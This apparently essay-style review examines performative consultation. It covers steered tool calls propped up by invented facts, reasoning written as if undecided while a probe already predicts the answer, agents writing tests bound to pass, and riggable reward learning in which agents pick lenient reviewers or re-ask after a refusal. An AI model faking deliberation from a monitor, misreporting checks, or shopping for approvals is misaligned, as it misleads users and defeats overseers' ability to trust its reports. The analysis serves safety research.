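Two other language models sorted these responses into categories, and agreed on the category for 161 of the cases where steering had induced a call. In 108 of them, the steered model invented a fact, a setting or a wish of the user's to support the call. In another 48, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it with a weak argument. Nothing in the text of the responses showed that steering had caused the call.

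The set-up probably inflates these numbers. The models had originally decided against a call, often because no suitable tool existed or some detail was missing, and it's hard to justify such a call without making something up. When steering suppressed calls instead, the judges found invented support in only 4 of the 88 cases they agreed on. More often the model hesitated at length or changed direction midway. For example, before steering, Qwen3-4B had no difficulty making the call to find a unisex salon in Pleasanton. With steering, its reasoning dwelt on whether the state was also needed, and it ended up requesting more information in what a reader would take for an ordinary clarifying question.

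### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked at a related problem in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They wanted to know when a model settles on its answer to a multiple-choice question, and whether its written reasoning admits this. They used three methods at successive points in the reasoning:

- A probe predicted the final answer from the activations.
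- The researchers cut the reasoning off and made the model answer immediately.
- A second language model, acting as a monitor, read the reasoning so far and reported which answer it had reached, if any.

If the probe can predict the answer long before the monitor can, the model is writing as though it were undecided. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning. They measure it by comparing how quickly the probe's and the monitor's predictions improve as the reasoning goes on. A score near 0 means they improve at the same rate.

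DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.417 on MMLU-Redux, which mostly tests recall, and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, which asks graduate-level science questions. The model usually had the answers to the easier MMLU-Redux questions from the start, but it seems to have worked out the GPQA-Diamond answers as it wrote. The difference was smaller for GPT-OSS, which scored 0.435 on MMLU-Redux and 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond.

Some delay is unavoidable because a text can't state its answer before it begins, so the individual examples are more convincing than the scores. When DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant, the probe showed over 90% confidence from the first step. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term, and it went through all four options three times without its confidence changing.

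Reasoning can still change a fairly firm early choice, as it did in another case. The question was about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, and it has a tempting answer that is correct only in Python 2. DeepSeek-R1 leaned towards that answer at first and reached 90% confidence in it after considering each option. At step 38 it turned to the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's reading switched to the right answer.

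Boppana and colleagues also counted moments in the text where the model backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realisation. These were about half as common in responses where the probe's confidence stayed above 90% throughout (0.020 per step, against 0.045 in the rest). These moments did not reliably come just before or just after a shift in the probe's reading.

Stopping the reasoning as soon as the probe reached 95% confidence cut 68% of the text on the easy questions and kept 97% of the accuracy. Most of the reasoning after that point made no difference to the result, though a reader could not have known this from the text.

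### Whether agents use what a tool returns

An agent that decides early to call a tool may still use the result, just as someone can decide to look up a train time without thinking and then catch the train the timetable lists. To find out whether the result matters, researchers have to change it and see what the agent does, which is the idea behind the answer-swap test.

*Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by replacing tool results with plausible but wrong ones. On average, the agents adopted the wrong result more than a third of the time for each of the three tools, and 68.0% of the time for web search. They often did so even when they had answered correctly without the tool. Some questioned the result in their reasoning, and even stated the right answer, but then gave the user the wrong one, rarely with a warning. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) changed only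 the tool's reply. Telling the agent to be sceptical helped only a little.

Unlike agents that consult performatively, these agents let the answer change what they do when it shouldn't. A needless call can therefore make them less accurate as well as waste resources. Suppose a model is right 98% of the time without searching, the search tool is wrong 5% of the time, and the model adopts two thirds of the wrong results. Searching then turns about 3.3% of its answers from right to wrong (0.98 × 0.05 × 2/3) and can correct at most the 2% that were already wrong.

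The evidence from models that work with images is more mixed. *ToolGate* (2026) made an agent answer immediately before and after tool calls, much as *TACO* does. When the first answer was right and the tool was wrong, the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of 309 cases (13.9%). It kept its own answer in most cases, but this doesn't show whether it weighed the tool's result or ignored it.

*The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use* (2026) separates these possibilities by intervening on the tools' output. It reports that models sometimes call a tool but the returned evidence has no effect, a pattern it names "Calling Without Looking". This is the closest match to a consultation that couldn't have changed anything. *With Tools or Because of Tools?* (2026) similarly found that most tool calls either confirmed what the model already believed or failed to fix a mistake. But that study relied on another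 model to judge each case, and a call that confirmed a belief might have overturned it if the result had been different.

Large text models also use tools to confirm their conclusions. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) describes Qwen3-235B-Thinking running Python to verify conclusions it had already reached. This is ordinary double-checking as long as the model would reconsider a conclusion that the Python output contradicted.

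Sometimes an agent follows a tool's result faithfully but has chosen the wrong tool. In a case from *AgentAbstain*, Gemini 3 Flash had to verify records that were spatially implausible. It called a verification tool that compared only the timestamps, so the records would have passed whatever locations they listed. The model then reported that the evidence was "in full alignment".

### Tests that are bound to pass

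A coding agent can write a check of this kind itself. Suppose it merges several configuration files, copies the merged settings into a test as the expected result, and runs the test. The test will pass even if the merge lost half the settings. If the agent then reports that all tests pass, the user will reasonably assume that the merge has been checked.

One way to detect such tests is to break the code on purpose. If a test still passes, it couldn't have caught that fault. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, uses this check, called mutation testing, in its test-writing tasks. Most models met the basic formal requirements, but the better ones were better at catching broken code and covering the cases the task asked for, and they tended to write fewer tests.

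In those tasks, the agent's only job is to write tests. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studied tests that agents write without being asked while fixing real software problems. Six models each attempted the same 500 problems.

| Model | Problems where it wrote test files | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
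| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file and solved nearly as many problems as the best model. That comparison is weak evidence about whether tests help, since a weaker model may need them more. Chen and colleagues therefore also changed the instructions for four models to encourage or discourage new test files. The change affected whether the agent wrote any test files on 37% to 93% of the problems, depending on the model. The number of problems solved changed by at most 13 out of 500, and no difference was statistically significant.

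The tests made little difference to the final result on average, but this doesn't mean the agents knew the tests would pass. About a fifth of the test runs ended in an error code, though some of those errors came from the environment or other commands. The test files also contained more statements that print a value than statements that check one. An agent may print a value to find out what its code does, whereas an agent that was only staging a check would have had more use for a passing test.

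## Choosing whom to ask so as to get the wanted answer

An agent that needs a check to pass can pick a lenient reviewer, just as it can write an easy test. For example, a colleague who complained about the old configuration files is more likely to approve deleting them than the person who runs the deployment server. If either of them can approve the deletion, the agent decides the outcome by choosing whom to ask, even if it then does exactly what that person says.

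Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, analyzed this problem mathematically for agents that learn their goals while they act. Such an agent starts out unsure which of several reward functions is right. A reward function states a goal precisely, as a rule that scores everything that happens during a task. The agent asks people which one to use, and their answers determine how its actions will score, so it has a reason to prefer some answers to others.

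### The child and the two parents

The running example is a child who can't decide whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child asks one parent and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to do well at, so the child scores 10 with the banker's reward function and 1 with the doctor's.

Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". Asking the mother is then worth 10 and asking the father 1, so the child asks the mother. Armstrong and colleagues say this is hardly learning, because the child chooses the career by choosing which parent to ask.

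This child would obey a surprising answer, unlike an agent that deletes files whatever its user says. If the mother said "doctor", the child would become a doctor. The consultation therefore isn't performative in the strict sense, and anyone who tested it by changing the mother's reply would conclude that it was genuine. But the child had already made the decision by choosing to ask the mother, and if the rest of the family believes she chose the career, the child has still laundered that decision. An agent can therefore launder a decision while obeying every answer it gets, if it chose whom to ask based on the answer it expected.

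### Riggable, unriggable and uninfluenceable learning

A learning process is riggable if the agent's own choices can shift the goal it expects to end up with, and unriggable if they can't. To state this exactly, let *h* be what has happened so far, *H* a complete history of the task, and *π* the agent's policy, meaning its plan for what to do in every situation. *P*(*R* | *H*) is the probability that the process gives to reward function *R* once the history is complete. The average reward function after *H* is then

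*e*(*H*) = Σ *P*(*R* | *H*) *R*

The process is unriggable if, from every point *h*, the sum

Σ *P*(*H* | *h*, *π*) *e*(*H*)

comes out the same for every policy *π*. The sum runs over all complete histories, and the probabilities in it come from the agent's prior, which is what it believes about the world before it starts.

The child's only choice is which parent to ask, so the process is unriggable exactly when both parents are equally likely to say "banker". Cases where the parents agree add equally to each parent's probability of saying "banker", so the condition holds exactly when "mother says banker, father says doctor" is as likely as "mother says doctor, father says banker".

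A learning process is uninfluenceable if the agent uses it to learn about a fact that the agent's actions cannot affect. The state of the world must determine which goal is correct, or at least how probable each goal is, and the agent's uncertainty about its goal must come entirely from its uncertainty about the world. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, because an agent can't expect to shift a fact in a chosen direction by observing it.

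The child's way of learning can belong to any of these classes, depending on what the child believes about the parents:

| The child's prior | Chance that the mother says "banker" | Chance that the father says "banker" | The learning process is |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | uninfluenceable |
| All four combinations of answers are equally likely | 1/2 | 1/2 | unriggable but influenceable |
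| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 1 | 0 | riggable |

The first two rows have the same probabilities, but only the first has a fact to discover. In the second, the mother may favour banking while the father favours medicine. The child would then become certain that banking is correct after asking the mother, or that medicine is after asking the father. The two careers can't both be correct in the same world, so the child's choice of parent must be determining the answer.

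Choosing whom to ask can do harm even when the possible answers are equally likely. Armstrong and colleagues describe an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and normally it earns a point if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it earns the point if its opponent wins. Each reward function still has a probability of one half, so the process is unriggable. The agent will make the swap anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

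The balance in the second row is also fragile. In an earlier blog post, *Reward function learning*, Armstrong (2018) points out that such a process can stop being unriggable once the agent learns more. Suppose the child reads the mother's diary and discovers that she would say "banker", but still has no idea what the father would say. Asking her is now worth 10, and asking him is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5. An agent that consults the same few people every day will similarly learn to predict them, so a rule that lets it choose its reviewer could be fair at first and become riggable later without anyone changing it.

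An uninfluenceable process doesn't have this weakness. Armstrong illustrates the difference with a ghost that already has a view about the child's career and takes over whichever parent the child asks. The child hears "banker" half the time from either parent, as before. But if the child finds the ghost's diary, the odds change equally for both parents, so the child still gains nothing by choosing between them. The ghost also illustrates a theorem in the 2020 paper. For any unriggable process, one can construct an uninfluenceable one, perhaps with a larger set of possible worlds, that leads to the same best behaviour.

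### A pointless question and an avoided one

Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a simulation on a four-by-three grid. Money lies one step north of the agent's starting square and a stethoscope one step south. The father is one step west and the mother two steps east. The banker's reward function gives 10 for reaching the money, the doctor's gives 1 for reaching the stethoscope, and both deduct 0.1 per step. The first parent the agent reaches tells it which reward function is correct. If it asks neither, its reward is the average of the two functions.

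The standard agent scores a plan by the reward function it will have at the end of that plan. The value of a policy is

*V*(*π*) = Σ *P*(*H* | *π*) Σ *P*(*R* | *H*) *R*(*H*)

where the outer sum runs over complete histories and the inner one over reward functions. The table applies this formula to the agent's main options in two situations. In both, the agent knows beforehand what each parent will say.

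| Plan | Mother will say "banker", father "doctor" | Both will say "doctor" |
|---|---|---|
| Take the money without asking | ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Take the stethoscope without asking | ½ × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Ask the mother, then do as she says | 10 − 0.5 = 9.5 | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 |
| Ask the father, then do as he says | 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 | 0.7 |

In the first situation, the agent walks to the mother, hears the answer it already knew, walks back and takes the money, earning 9.5 in total. Going straight to the money would have earned 9.9 under the banker's reward function. But that plan is worth only 4.9 under the agent's formula, because the money counts for half until the mother's answer is part of the history, even though the agent already knows what she will say.

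In the second situation, both parents will say "doctor". Asking either of them would earn the agent at most 0.7, so it asks neither and takes the money, expecting 4.9. Under the doctor's reward function, which both parents would have named, it earns −0.1, when going straight to the stethoscope would have earned it 0.9.

One rule produces both results because the agent's knowledge of the parents affects its forecast but not its goal, which only an answer it has received can change. It therefore asks when it expects the answer to raise its score and stays silent when it expects the answer to lower it, though it doesn't need information in either case. A coding agent that followed this rule would ask about the deletions it expected its user to approve and not about the others. Almost all the answers on record would be approvals, and anyone who judged the agent by counting its needless questions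 would mistake the missing questions for efficiency.

The loss of 0.4 in the first situation probably understates the harm. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the mother's answer is correct, and she happens to name the goal the agent prefers. If the father's answer were correct, the same trip would earn −0.5 when 0.9 was available.

In another test, all four combinations of answers were equally likely, so the agent couldn't predict either parent's answer. It asked the father because he was closer, and expected an average score of 5.2. Measured by the mother's answer, its average was 2.45, because the parents disagreed half the time, and in those cases it pursued the wrong goal and scored −0.3. An agent that walked the extra distance to ask the mother averaged 5.0.

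The researchers trained each agent 1,000 times by trial and error. The results mostly confirm the arithmetic, as expected with only 36 possible states. They don't show how common such behaviour is in larger systems.

### When rigging leads to certain loss

The trip to the mother is worse than going straight to the money, whichever goal is right. It earns 9.5 instead of 9.9 under the banker's reward function and −0.5 instead of −0.1 under the doctor's. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty. They prove that an agent never does this if its learning process is unriggable and it follows the best policy by its own formula.

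According to the theorem, a process is riggable if and only if someone could relabel its reward functions, without changing its structure, so that the agent's best plan would lead to certain loss. A riggable process doesn't always lead to certain loss under its original labels. In the original example, the child gives up nothing under either reward function by asking the mother instead of the father.

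In the child's case, a penalty of 1 for asking the mother is enough to expose the problem. The child still prefers to ask her, expecting 10 − 1 = 9 compared with 1 for asking the father. But the child gives up a point under either reward function to get the wanted answer, since asking the father would have scored 10 instead of 9 for a banker and 1 instead of 0 for a doctor. A designer therefore can't conclude that a riggable process is safe because it has done no damage so far, since a small change in the penalties for different actions could expose the problem.

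### Asking for information or for endorsement

In the comments under *Reward function learning*, Armstrong and a commenter briefly debated whether such an agent has any reason to ask. The commenter proposed that an AI system should ask people about the cases with the highest value of information. Armstrong objected that this could be extremely manipulative. If some series of questions would probably end with a person agreeing to a lobotomy and a life of drugged pleasure, the system would have a motive to find it.

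The commenter replied that a question isn't worth much if you already know how the person will answer. The commenter also appealed to conservation of expected evidence, the rule that the possible beliefs after an answer must average out to the belief before it. A system that follows this rule can't expect any series of questions to push its conclusions in a chosen direction. Armstrong answered that known answers are "the entire problem" if the programmers have made asking a human count as an endorsement of the plan rather than as a way to get information the system needs. Armstrong agreed with the second point and said the commenter had just defined an unriggable process.

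They are each right about a different agent. The gridworld agent's question to the mother has a value of information of zero, but the agent values asking it at 4.6 (9.5 minus 4.9) because her answer changes the reward function. An agent that treats answers as evidence has no use for one it can predict, but an agent that treats them as authorisation can find a predictable answer more useful than an uncertain one because it knows what it will get.

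But the commenter was too optimistic about how much conservation of expected evidence would achieve. The chess agent satisfies it and still swaps its reward, and so does the agent that asks the father because he is closer. The commenter mainly worried that a system might become confident and wrong about what people want. It would then see little value in asking them, even if it satisfied conservation of expected evidence.

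### Fixing in advance whose answer counts

Armstrong and colleagues propose a remedy that works for any learning process, and explain it using the example of an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward function that someone wrote in an envelope an hour ago can only find out what the envelope contains. If it is told to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write the instructions itself. The remedy is to tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent can still put a message in the envelope, but the message is not evidence of what would otherwise have been there.

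The general method has the designer pick a default policy, *π*₀, and define the correct goal as the one the agent would have learned by following it. In each possible world *w*, the probability that *R* is correct becomes

*P*(*R* | *w*) = Σ *P*(*H* | *π*₀, *w*) *P*(*R* | *H*)

This depends on the world and on the default, but not on what the agent does, so the process is uninfluenceable. In the gridworld, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so the correct goal was whatever she would say. The agent that already knew her answer went directly to the money, for a reward of 9.9, or to the stethoscope, for 0.9. The agent that didn't know asked her. The father's opinion now mattered only as evidence of hers.

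With this method, the hard part is choosing the default. Armstrong notes that "ask the infant" can be just as uninfluenceable as "ask the adult", even when the infant answers at random, and so can "learn what the adult wants, and do the opposite". In the comments on the post, Armstrong suggests using as the default an agent that learns but doesn't try to maximise anything, and adds that nobody has yet defined such an agent. The designer must also define "asking" and "parent" in terms that the agent can't reinterpret.

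Most of this has to happen before the agent starts work. Armstrong and colleagues expect that almost any process people can modify while it runs will be riggable. People usually want to be able to correct an agent halfway through, so they may have to tolerate some rigging, as the 2018 post suggests.

Another limit is that the counterfactual agent doesn't consult the mother if it can predict her answer. That is sensible if her answer is only information about the right goal, but a predicted "yes" isn't consent, so the limit matters more for approvals than for careers. The same method would let an agent delete the configuration files because its user would have agreed. The designer could add a reward for getting the user's actual approval first, but then the agent would again have a reason to obtain a "yes".

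### When only one person can answer

An agent with nobody else to ask can still influence the answer. Armstrong and colleagues mention an algorithm that has to ask users for a secret password and is rewarded when they enter it correctly. If it can send them any message, its best policy is to tell them the password while asking for it.

Requests for consent have a similar structure. In a case that Armstrong has used to show this, an AI system knows that an operation would help a patient but cannot operate without the patient's consent. Its reward function might be

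*R* = *C* × *R*(operation) + (1 − *C*) × *R*(no operation)

where *C* is 1 if the patient consents and 0 otherwise. If the outcome is worth 8 with the operation and 3 without it, the system gains 5 by turning a "no" into a "yes", and so it will try to persuade the patient. The child's reward has the same form, with "the parent I asked said banker" in place of consent. But in this case the formula looks like something a good hospital might want. Doctors do try to persuade patients to have operations that would help them, and they shouldn't operate on those who still refuse.

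Armstrong concludes that the formula alone can't separate rigging from legitimate behaviour, and that the hard part is defining genuine consent and acceptable persuasion. Under a stricter definition, *C* would equal 1 only if the patient knew the risks and was free to refuse, so the system would gain nothing by hiding a risk. But the system would still gain by choosing the order in which to present the facts, or by raising the subject when the patient was tired, and any list of such tricks would probably be incomplete.

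A ban on all influence wouldn't work either. As Armstrong says in the comments on the 2018 post, a person who answers a question about their preferences may discover what they want, or form a new preference on the spot. Both can be good, and Armstrong sees no clear line between helping someone do this and manipulating them.

The patient has a protection that the child's parents lack, because the surgeon can't get a "yes" from anyone else instead. But if the patient is unconscious and has two adult children who disagree about the operation, a surgeon who may ask either of them can choose the one who will agree, just as the child can choose between two parents. A hospital rule that names the decision-maker beforehand removes that choice.

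### Agents that need an approval on record

Unlike the agents in these proofs, agents built on language models don't keep a list of candidate reward functions and update it during a task, and they don't calculate the value of every plan. But an approval can still affect their rewards. If developers train an agent with a score that requires an approval in the log, or an organisation only accepts work that someone has signed off, the agent benefits from getting the approval whether or not it learns anything from it.

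Suppose an agent scores 10 for a completed deletion with an approval on record and 0 otherwise. One reviewer approves 95% of such requests and another approves 60%. The agent's expected score is 9.5 with the lenient reviewer and 6 with the strict one, so to maximize its score it should ask the lenient one. If only the strict reviewer is available but the agent may ask up to three times, and each request independently has a 60% chance of approval, the chance of getting an approval is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. Human reviewers would probably remember having refused, but an automated reviewer might not.

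If the score penalises the agent for overriding a refusal but doesn't require it to ask, the safest course is to avoid hearing a "no" by not asking, as in the experiment where both parents would have said "doctor". A rule that requires approval pushes the agent towards the opposite fault, though both rules seem sensible.

A score can also reward an agent for getting approval after it has acted. *Reward function learning* describes a robot that can either cook or wash, with a lever that sets which of the two counts as its goal. Its best plan is to cook two pizzas and then set the lever to cooking. Setting the lever produces no pizza and only justifies the cooking. An agent that deletes files and then asks permission to delete them is doing much the same thing, if its score depends on getting approval but not on when.

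It is unclear whether training would teach a language model to pick lenient reviewers. Training would have to include several reviewers, and the model would have to be able to tell them apart. Asking again after a refusal is probably easier to learn, because it requires only one reviewer and a score that doesn't count the earlier "no".

There is little direct evidence that language-model agents do either. Tests of clarifying questions typically give the agent a single simulated user, so it can't choose whom to ask. The nearest case is the Cursor agent, which got around its user's refusal but didn't look for someone who would say yes. For now, the claim that agents will shop for approvals is based on their incentive to do so.

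This incentive can be measured. If any of several reviewers can approve an action, the most the agent can gain by choosing among them is the difference between the highest and lowest chance of approval, which is 35 percentage points in the example above. An organisation can reduce this to zero by assigning the reviewer before the agent makes its request, and can discourage repeated requests by keeping every refusal in the log next to the eventual approval. The agent would still decide how to word the request, when to send it and, unless someone else defines this, which of its actions need approval.

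## How people consult after they have decided

People sought approvals they didn't need long before AI agents existed. Psychologists have run experiments on useless questions, and English judges have developed rules against consultations held only for show. Some of this behaviour comes from misjudging the value of information, and an agent could make the same mistake. The rest comes from wanting to look competent or avoid blame, and it is less clear that an agent would have those motives or anything that works like them.

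### Wanting a test that can't change the treatment

Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988), in *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, gave people medical problems about invented diseases. In the best-known one, a patient has an 80% chance of having globoma. If she doesn't have it, she has either popitis or flapemia. Each disease has its own treatment, which does nothing for the other two. The only test is a scan, which is always positive for popitis, always negative for flapemia, and equally likely to be positive or negative for globoma. Participants had to say whether the doctor should order it.

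Out of 100 such patients, 80 have globoma, and about 40 of those will have a positive scan. Even if the other 20 all have popitis, a patient with a positive scan is twice as likely to have globoma as popitis. The same reasoning applies to a negative scan and flapemia. If the diseases are equally serious, the doctor should therefore treat the patient for globoma whatever the scan finds. Yet many subjects said they needed more tests when they already had enough information, according to Changing Minds' *Information Bias*, a short online summary of the research.

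The scan always rules out one of the two rarer diseases, and if those are equally likely, its expected information gain is 0.2 bits. But its value of information is zero. People who want the scan seem to value certainty for its own sake, and an agent that chose its questions by information gain alone would order it too. People can make this mistake without wanting to look careful, and it isn't dishonest, since the person ordering the scan wants to know the result.

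### Waiting for a useless answer and then acting on it

A useless question can do more harm than wasting the price of a scan. Bastardi and Shafir (1998), in *On the Pursuit and Misuse of Useless Information*, asked students to imagine they were loan officers at a bank. A recent graduate with a well-paid job had applied for a mortgage but had left a $5,000 debt unpaid for three months. Of the students who knew from the start that the debt was $5,000, 71% rejected the application. A second group had two conflicting reports, so the debt could be either $5,000 or $25,000, and they could decide immediately or wait a day to find out which.

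Most of the second group had no reason to wait. If they would reject an applicant who owed $5,000, they would surely reject one who owed $25,000, as 92% of another group did. Under what decision theorists call the sure-thing principle, someone who would make the same choice whatever the answer is can choose without knowing it. But 75% of the second group waited. When they learned that the debt was $5,000, 72% of them approved the mortgage. Including those who hadn't waited, 56% of the group approved it, compared with 29% of the group that had known the amount from the start.

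The table gives the results for six decisions. In each case, everyone who waited learned the fact in the second column.

| Decision | The fact | Chose this, knowing the fact from the start | Waited for the fact | Chose this, when the fact was uncertain at first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve a mortgage | The debt is $5,000, not $25,000 | 29% | 75% | 56% |
| Register for a course | The less popular professor is teaching | 82% | 56% | 71% |
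| Admit a student | The average grade is B, not A | 57% | 74% | 46% |
| Buy a CD player on sale | An unrelated repair will cost $90, not nothing | 91% | 69% | 55% |
| Accept another player's split of $10 | The offer is $2, not $5 | 80% | 43% | 65% |
| Enter a raffle for a cassette player | The winner must pay $30, not $10 | 57% | 32% | 23% |

Bastardi and Shafir think people who wait for a fact infer from the waiting that it must matter. Someone who waits a day and then learns that the applicant's debt is $5,000, the smaller of two possible figures, seems to take this as good news and approves the loan. When the other possible figure was $1,000, the same $5,000 debt became bad news, and only 29% of those who waited approved the loan.

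A variation on the CD player problem supports this explanation. When students waited to find out about the repair, 42% bought the player. When the option to wait instead included the detail that the shops were already closed for the day, 74% of those who waited bought it. The delay and the news were identical, so the difference came from the reason for waiting. The effect also almost disappeared when people saw both versions of the problem, with only one person in 34 switching from buying to not buying.

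Unlike a doctor who orders the scan but can still give the right treatment afterwards, the loan officers let a question change a decision it should not have affected. Their error is also the reverse of a performative consultation, where the answer should affect the decision but doesn't. If someone tested the loan officers by changing the reply, their decisions would probably change, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the question had been worth asking.

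All this assumes that people choose better when they know the fact from the start. Bastardi and Shafir defend this by pointing out that there is only one way to know about a $5,000 debt, but many ways to be uncertain about it, which lead to different decisions. They accept that waiting for the fact could improve a decision if people normally paid it too little attention.

Most of the evidence comes from hypothetical choices. Of the two tests with real stakes, the $10 split is the better one, with 133 students. The raffle experiment had only 45, and the percentages imply that seven of them waited, five of whom then declined to enter. More than half of the students who could wait had declined without waiting, so waiting can't account for the whole drop. Shafir later found a similar pattern among dialysis nurses asked about donating a kidney to a relative. According to Princeton University,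 65% were willing if they had first decided to be tested for compatibility, but only 44% if they had known from the start that they were suitable.

Observers also assume that a question must have mattered to the decision. When Bastardi and Shafir asked people to predict what a loan officer would do about the $5,000 debt, 70% expected approval if the officer had waited to learn the amount, and 20% expected it if the officer had known the amount all along. A manager reading an agent's log could easily make the same assumption about the agent's questions.

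It is uncertain whether agents make this error themselves. A language model may not draw inferences from its own behaviour as people do, but its question stays in the text it is continuing, which could lead it to give the reply more weight. An experiment could test this by putting a fact in the task description in half the runs and making the agent ask for it in the others. Since the fact would be the same, any consistent difference in what the agent did would come from having asked.

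### Taking advice to share responsibility

Bastardi and Shafir suggest that some people may wait for information to appear responsible. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, found signs of a related motive. They gave people low, medium or high levels of training in a task where some judgements were more important than others. They then tested them without feedback but let them take advice.

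Even experienced people took some advice from novices, as though they didn't like to refuse help completely. Everyone took more from advisers more experienced than themselves, as one would expect of people trying to be accurate. But experienced people also took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements. *Taking advice* interprets this as sharing responsibility when a mistake would be serious.

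Wanting to be accurate doesn't obviously explain that last result on its own. If the best estimate gives an adviser's opinion a weight of 20%, that weight is right however important the judgement is. However, people may make less effort to use advice when little depends on it, which would produce the same pattern even if they weren't thinking about blame.

People who share responsibility in this way are really sharing it, because the advice affected their judgements. Philosophers use the term "agency laundering" for the further step of hiding one's own responsibility behind someone or something else.

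Training could give an agent an incentive similar to the human fear of blame. Suppose a developer penalises mistakes heavily when the agent acted alone and lightly when someone had approved the action. The agent then does better by asking for approval whenever a mistake would be serious, even if the person it asks knows less than it does.

### Why organisations gather more than they use

Organisations have further reasons to ask for information they don't need. The classic account, Feldman and March's *Information in Organizations as Signal and Symbol* (1981), describes organisations as collecting a lot of information that has little to do with any decision, gathering much of the evidence for a decision after making it, and complaining of having too little information while ignoring what they have.

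Part of the explanation is that the people who request information often have another department gather it. Managers are also blamed more for lacking a crucial fact than for ordering ten useless reports. Organisations collect some information to watch for surprises, without a particular decision in mind. And because people who supply information often care about the outcome, managers learn to discount what they are told, even when they asked for it.

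Feldman and March's best-known explanation is that gathering information signals competence. Outsiders can rarely judge a decision by its result, which comes late and depends partly on luck, so they judge how the manager reached it. Where people admire careful, reasoned decisions, a manager who commissions studies and consults colleagues looks competent.

Consulting can persist as a signal of competence long after it has stopped revealing much about the people who do it. Suppose half of all managers are competent, and that 99% of the competent ones consult before a major decision, as do 90% of the others. Seeing a manager consult should raise an observer's estimate that the manager is competent from 50% to only 52%, while seeing one decide without consulting should lower it to 9%. Because skipping the consultation would badly damage a manager's reputation, nearly all managers consult, whether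 or not they need the answers.

People may order reports as insurance rather than for show. Suppose a report costs 1, has a 5% chance of being needed later, and saves 40 if it is. The expected saving is 2, so the report is worth ordering even though 95% of such reports will never be used. A large number of unread reports is therefore weak evidence that anyone ordered them for show.

The two explanations lead to different predictions. A manager who wants insurance would order the report even if nobody else will know about it, and would keep it somewhere easy to find. A manager who wants to look competent would order more reports when superiors are watching. A report that arrives after the decision can't have insured against a mistaken decision, though it might still protect the manager from criticism. Feldman and March argue mainly from theory and earlier studies of organisations, and they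 don't measure how much each mechanism contributes.

Several of these mechanisms could affect AI agents. The lopsided blame closely resembles AskBench's training method, which penalised answering too early more heavily than asking an irrelevant question. An agent may also sensibly read a file as insurance, even if it will probably never need it.

Signalling requires an observer who rewards the appearance of care and can't easily check the result, so an agent can do it even though it has no career to protect. The observer can be a grader who scores the agent's transcripts or a company that gives the agent more freedom after reading its logs. In the experiment that rewarded a model for how good its questions sounded, those questions made an agent less successful on unfamiliar tasks.

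### Replying to a decision already made

For *Groups and the Limited Pluralism of the Set-Piece Consultation* (2012), the LSE GV314 Group, made up of staff and students at the London School of Economics, surveyed 383 people who had written their organisation's response to one of 44 British government consultations. Of those who gave an opinion on consultations in general, 56% agreed that the government had usually made up its mind beforehand, and 12% disagreed. Yet the average organisation put the equivalent of more than nine weeks of one person's work into its replies each year.

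The organisations that replied had some reason to do so. Among those who had read the government's published response and answered a question about changes, 62% thought the government had altered details of the policy, 14% thought it had altered the general direction, and a quarter thought nothing had changed. These are impressions, and they come only from organisations that still replied, but they fit the group's account of how officials work. By the time a consultation opens, a minister has usually approved the main policy. Officials then use the replies to look for consequences they have missed and to adjust how the policy will work, and they use the consultation to tell people that a change is coming.

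Some respondents also have an audience in mind. When asked for their main reason for responding, 32% chose their members' concerns and 14% chose offering facts. An organisation may not expect to change the policy but still want its members to see that it tried.

A decision can be partly settled. Ministers who have settled a policy but not its details can consult honestly about the details, provided they don't present this as a consultation on the policy. The same distinction applies to AI agents, because it doesn't depend on any human motive. An agent that has already decided to merge some configuration files can still ask a real question about what to call the new one. It would mislead its user only if it later reported that it had consulted the user about the merger.

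### The four Gunning requirements

English courts have had to decide when a consultation is too empty to count. In 1985, a High Court judge quashed a decision by the London borough of Brent to close two schools, because the council hadn't properly consulted the people affected, particularly the parents. The judge accepted four requirements that one of the lawyers, a Mr Sedley, had put forward. They are known as the Gunning requirements, after the name of the case:

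1. The authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage.
2. It must give enough reasons for a proposal to let people consider it intelligently and respond.
3. It must allow adequate time for them to do so.
4. It must conscientiously take the replies into account when it makes the final decision.

Each of the four requirements forbids one way of making the replies useless: asking after the authority has committed itself, hiding the reasons that people would need to challenge, closing the consultation before they can prepare a response, and leaving the responses unread. The requirements don't oblige the authority to do what people ask, so a council can properly consider a thousand objections and still go ahead with its plan unchanged.

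The formative stage can be hard to identify. Rhion Jones, who founded the Consultation Institute, gives the example of a health authority that spends three years planning a hospital and then consults the public about where to put it. If the authority asks much earlier, it may have nothing definite to propose, but once the plans are complete, they may be too expensive to change. Agents have a similar problem, since a draft gives the user something to react to but also makes some replies harder to act on.

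Conscientious consideration is even harder to verify, because an authority could ignore every reply and still publish a thorough summary of them. The other three requirements are easier to check, using evidence such as dates and the wording of documents.

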